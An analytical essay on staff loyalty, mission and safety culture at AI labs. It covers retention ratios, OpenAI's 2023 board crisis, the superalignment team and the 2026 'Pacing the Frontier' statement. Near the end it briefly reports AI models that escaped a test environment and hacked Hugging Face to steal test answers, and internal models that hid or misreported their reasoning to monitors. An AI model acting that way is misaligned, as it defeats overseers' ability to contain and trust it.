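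SignalFire's figures, published in May 2025 before Meta's campaign, fit poorly with Altman's claim. OpenAI's staff stayed only slightly longer than Meta's, though the Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not separate out its AI division. DeepMind's staff stayed almost as long as Anthropic's, perhaps partly because some researchers' contracts reportedly barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, during which they were still paid.

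Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. The companies' relative size and popularity may explain some of this. SignalFire cautioned that a similar flow from DeepMind was partly to be expected when one lab is large and established and the other is a popular start-up. The profiles are self-reported and may have wrong dates. The people who had completed two years at Anthropic by the end of 2024 had joined when the company was very young, its shares were risky and its mission was much of what it had to offer, so their loyalty is weak evidence about people who joined later.

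The newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, executives and non-technical staff, and may have missed some people it should have counted. For 2025, Zeki found 22 arrivals for every departure at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

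### What the ratio measures

Fast growth inflates these ratios, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that staff are more loyal. Suppose two labs with equally loyal staff each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. If one hires 20 people, it ends with 110 and a ratio of 2, while if the other hires 110, it ends with 200 and a ratio of 11.

The effect of growth can be removed with a little algebra. If r is the ratio, a lab hires r people for each one who leaves, so it grows by r − 1 people per departure. If g is its growth over the year as a share of its opening headcount, then

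departures as a share of opening headcount = g / (r − 1).

Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. The formula then gives about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7).

| Lab | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure, 2025 | Yearly growth since 2022 | Departures as share of opening headcount |
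|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% | about 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% | about 21% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 | Not reported | Unknown |

So OpenAI's departure rate was about three times Anthropic's, while the raw ratios suggest a factor of almost four. The calculation assumes each lab grew in 2025 at its average rate since 2022, which is surely not exactly right. But only a very large error would close the gap. If Anthropic grew by 152% in 2025, OpenAI would have to have grown by only 34% for the two departure rates to match.

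As a rough check, OpenAI's loss of a third of its recruits over two years works out at about 18% a year, and Anthropic's 80% two-year retention at about 11%. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies left each year. Attrition rates often use average headcount over the year, which is much higher than opening headcount at labs growing this fast. On that basis, the Zeki figures give about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI, so Anthropic is still below the 9% rate and OpenAI above it.

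Meta's ratio is harder to interpret, and comparing it with OpenAI's may overstate how well OpenAI kept its staff. Nolan gave no growth rate for Meta, but put hiring growth across the sector at 23% a year. If Meta's research staff grew at that rate in 2025, a ratio of 3 would mean it lost about 12% of the researchers it had at the start of the year, a smaller share than OpenAI did. Meta would have had to grow by about 41% to lose people as fast as OpenAI. This is possible, since Meta was hiring heavily, but the ratios alone don't show that OpenAI's missionaries were more loyal than Meta's supposed mercenaries.

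Anthropic's lead is much smaller in another SignalFire count, reported by OODA Loop. Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, against 2.18 at OpenAI and 2.07 at Meta. The companies rank in the same order as in Zeki's data, but the ratios can't be reconciled. At Zeki's growth rate, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost about 90% of its starting headcount in a year. SignalFire and Zeki must have counted different people or different kinds of move. Anthropic leads OpenAI in all of these data sets, so its lead is probably real, but the size is uncertain.

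DeepMind's decline suggests that purpose does affect turnover. Its ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, while Google was steering it towards commercial products and restricting what researchers could publish. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This resembles the breach of trust that the Stanford start-up researchers described when leaders change the terms on which people joined. But staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

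### When the mission makes people rich

Anthropic's success creates a problem that Altman's slogan doesn't address. A lab may attract missionaries while its shares are a gamble, but mercenaries will want to join too once the shares are likely to make them rich. A source told Axios in August 2026 that Amodei was worried about new people coming for the money rather than the mission.

Anthropic tries to screen for motive in a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. It is unclear whether Anthropic added the stock question in response to its rising value. Two former employees said it was not part of the interview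 when they were there, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, show that candidates were asked it in 2025.

Candidates can easily give the right answer to the question without meaning it. One candidate on Blind admitted to having said "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and thought that the interviewer disliked the answer. A shrewd mercenary would say something else, and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. Unless interviewers are good at detecting insincerity, they may reject honest people who care about both money and safety while accepting people who have rehearsed. A sacrifice would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not ask recruits for anything comparable to its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth.

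Doubts about newcomers' motives can do damage even if most of them are sincere. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic had done very well at making sure that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Colleagues cannot easily tell missionaries from mercenaries while rising share prices give both a reason to stay. A better test will come in the months after a stock market debut, once employees are free to sell their shares and those who came for the money can leave with it.

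### Two experiments on who applies

Economists have tested this kind of sorting in field experiments, and two of the best-known, both on recruiting community health workers, had different results. Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) studied recruitment for a new health promoter job in 315 Ugandan villages. Applicants did not know what the job would pay, so she could randomly vary whether they heard a low, medium or high figure for expected earnings. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made the post more likely to be filled. But they also led people to believe that the job did less good for the community, and those who most wanted to help became less likely to apply. This was a loss because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

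*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment during a national drive to recruit health workers in Zambia. The 48 districts were randomly assigned advertisements that stressed either career prospects or service to the community. The job and salary were the same everywhere, so any later difference in performance came from who had been recruited. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less concerned with helping others, but only among the less able, who were mostly not hired. The extra applicants they attracted at the top were more able and just as committed. Health workers recruited through the career advertisements made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served was about 25% lower.

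One reason for the difference is what the advertisements offered. In Uganda, a high earnings figure changed what applicants thought the job was for, while in Zambia the prospect of a career appealed to able people without making the work seem less useful. Another reason is that the Zambian recruiters could reject weaker candidates, who included most of the less committed ones. Using money to attract more applicants is riskier where ability and commitment do not go together, or where there are few applicants to choose from.

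Anthropic looks more like the Zambian case in some ways. It has many strong applicants, and most of them know its stated purpose before they hear about the pay, so a high salary is unlikely to mislead them about the job. But the Zambian result depended on the most able applicants being as committed as those drawn by the other advertisements. Nobody has shown this of AI researchers, and shares that could be worth tens of millions of dollars are a much stronger attraction than promotion in a health service. If able mercenaries also apply, Anthropic cannot screen them out by hiring on ability.

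## What committed staff have done about safety

Even a lab that hired only missionaries would have to decide which mission they served. Altman's message combined two aims, building AGI and building it "in a good way". *How we think about safety and alignment* gives OpenAI's formal mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and describes safety as "core" to it. Altman's two aims conflict when proper testing would delay a model by months, or when a safety team and a product team want the same chips.

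Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI working on safety, called his colleagues there "dead serious about the mission of getting AI right for humankind" in *Openness on OpenAI* (2024). When readers pressed him, he added that people there sometimes had "wildly different ways of operationalizing what it means". As a temporary contractor he held no equity, but he admitted that he had mostly met people who cared about safety.

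### Why commitment could help or hurt

Committed staff may act as a check on a company, because they notice when it departs from its purpose, complain, and will give up money to leave if nothing changes. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a "countries plan" to make governments compete to fund the company, and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker profile, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. One opponent of the plan thought the prospect of losing staff had mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the plan was never serious.

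But conviction can also lead staff to excuse risks. Someone who thinks AGI is coming anyway, and that their own lab is the most careful, has a reason to want that lab to get there first. They may then accept shortcuts they would call reckless in a rival, and staff at every lab can reason this way at the same time. Equity adds to the pressure, because a long pause would make it worth less. Missionaries may therefore be protecting a belief as well as their shares, which are all that mercenaries have to protect.

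Staff behaviour can separate these effects only when safety and money pull in opposite directions, so it matters what people stood to lose.

### The 2023 letter to OpenAI's board

The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman on 17 November 2023, accusing him of not being "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had compiled seventy pages of Slack messages about Altman and Brockman. He had concluded that Altman's behaviour did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

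By the following Monday night, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the holdout directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers accused the board of undermining the mission, so both sides were appealing to the mission. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the firing.

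The signers risked little by threatening to leave. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce had promised to match the pay of anyone who left. They stood to lose more money if Altman didn't return, because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called that deal "as good as dead" without him. The Information reported that the sale, which could reach $1 billion or more, was back on track once he returned. The threat was also partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed a Business Insider report that staff had little wish to work at Microsoft.

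None of this proves that people signed for the money. The board had explained very little, and someone who thought Altman's OpenAI offered the best chance of safe AGI would have signed as well. Both motives favoured Altman, so the signatures don't show which one people acted on. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) took the harsher view that most employees preferred a conventional start-up, whose prospects would make their equity worth millions.

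The episode's effect on governance is clearer. The directors had the formal power to dismiss a chief executive whom they did not trust with AGI, but they could not run a company whose staff were about to walk out. Altman was back within five days. Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, whom investors were thought to prefer, joined the board. A staff threat to quit, which had earlier stopped the countries plan, this time removed a check on the company. An independent investigation into the allegations against Altman ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew.

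### The superalignment team

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", potentially worth more than $1 billion. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

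The two percentages are not quite comparable. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, whereas the reported share is of the company's total, which may have been growing fast. The total would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of it to equal the promised amount, and twentyfold for 1%. OpenAI might also have meant to deliver most of it later. But when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, made neither argument. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving the better hardware for work that made money. Farrow and Marantz noted that OpenAI disputes this.

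Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". His remark shows a weakness in Altman's slogan. A lab can retain missionaries partly by making promises about the mission, but unlike equity, those promises come with no set schedule for when the lab must deliver.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split up their team and merged it into others. Leike said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left soon afterwards, suggested that OpenAI was dividing the teams that raised concerns (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

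These resignations are better evidence of conviction than the 2023 letter, since the people who left gave up senior jobs at the leading lab. But they had much less effect than the letter, in which nearly everyone threatened to leave at once and to which the board gave way within days. OpenAI could carry on with its products after about half of the AGI safety staff left one by one, and it had fewer critics inside.

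### The price of criticising OpenAI

Leaving OpenAI did not free people to speak, either. In May 2024 Vox published leaked documents showing how the company pressed departing employees to sign strict agreements not to criticise it or disclose information about it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Gizmodo reported that most departing employees signed. OpenAI responded that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

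OpenAI then removed some of the harsher terms and set up an anonymous hotline for staff concerns. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from discussing risks. Platformer was sympathetic but found the charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Some employees believed this, but Microsoft denied it. The New Yorker later reported what may be the same episode, a release in India without a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored".

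The agreements make people's motives harder to judge. Before May 2024, a former employee's silence could have meant contentment, indifference or fear of losing a lot of money. Even a sincere missionary with a family to support might well have signed. OpenAI could correct much of this problem by changing the contract, whatever kind of people it hired.

### How OpenAI's safety work looked from inside

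The departures do not show that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety. Krueger herself said that many people were still working on policy and ethics, and Goldman counted "many dozens" still working on AI safety. The most useful later account comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He joined in May 2024, as the superalignment team was breaking up, and left about a year later. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* (2025) reported that he left without a quarrel, wanting a fresh start after finding it hard to go from running his own company to being one of 3,000 employees.

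French-Owen wrote that his colleagues wanted to do the right thing and that a large group was developing safety systems. As Gizmodo quoted him, he saw more attention to "practical risks" (such as hate speech, self-harm, help with making bioweapons and attempts to hijack a model through its instructions) than to "theoretical ones" (such as AI seeking power or improving itself too fast to control).

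His account and Leike's can both be true, since OpenAI had plenty of safety work but less of it concerned the danger the superalignment team was created to address. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* (2026) reports that Altman gave the New Yorker a similar explanation for the departures, saying his "vibes" did not fit much traditional AI safety work. He promised OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to make sure AGI benefited everyone.

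People can fairly disagree about whether OpenAI chose the right risks. Putting self-harm ahead of an escaping AI was a reasonable position in 2025, but it became harder to defend after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

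On 28 July 2026, a week after that disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they turned to the government because a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals.

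The signers came from both sides of Altman's divide. Mark Chen, who had compared Meta's recruiting to a burglary, signed for OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had recruited from OpenAI, signed as Meta's chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quoted a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared first-day signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
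|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The shares are a poor measure of how many researchers agreed, because the totals include people in sales and other jobs far from research, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Anthropic's lead does fit its reputation for caution.

Staff also risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Dario Amodei signed it. A slowdown that bound every lab would not make any of them fall behind the others, so staff could support one without acting against their interests as shareholders. Some still saw a risk or disliked publicity, and 267 of the 1,134 signatures in akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), were anonymous.

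The statement's wording also helped. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but approved, because the ambiguity brought in more signatures. Altman's word "mission" is also ambiguous enough to bring in more people.

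Both companies slowed some of their work that summer, more likely because of the security breaches than the statement. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could be used for cyberattacks, though the model was out by early September. Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

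### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon gave up more than the signers had when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised both companies, so he is unlikely to have been trying to help a rival.

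Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. By his account, their conviction became an excuse for taking risks. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

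Two senior colleagues of the Anthropic researcher who resigned largely agreed with him in public but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

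Their decision to stay may not be the rationalisation that Coxon described, because if everyone as worried as Hubinger left, Anthropic would probably go on building with less worried people, much as OpenAI did after 2024. Staying makes sense if Anthropic's presence among the leading labs makes the others safer, or if its safety staff can stop a dangerous project. It makes much less sense if Anthropic mainly adds another fast competitor, and staff could be sincere in either case.

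*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Later that month Hubinger, quoting an essay by Amodei on pacing AI, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

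### Doubts about unreleased models

By November the doubts had spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two labs, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

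Two dozen sources cannot show how common these views are at two companies with about 16,000 employees in total. The sources have some credibility because they were arguing against their own financial interests. Anthropic had just gone public, and a halt to new models could lower the value of both companies. However, most of the sources were anonymous, and they had not given up their jobs.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It also objected to keeping the best models for internal use, since "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good objection, because a lab that withheld its strongest model from customers could still use it to build the next one, and the race could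 continue even though the lab's staff felt they were being cautious.

Staff at either lab could try to halt training by threatening to leave together, a tactic OpenAI's employees used in 2023, but there is no public sign that they have tried. The 2023 threat protected employees' shares, while a threat aimed at halting training would put those shares at risk.
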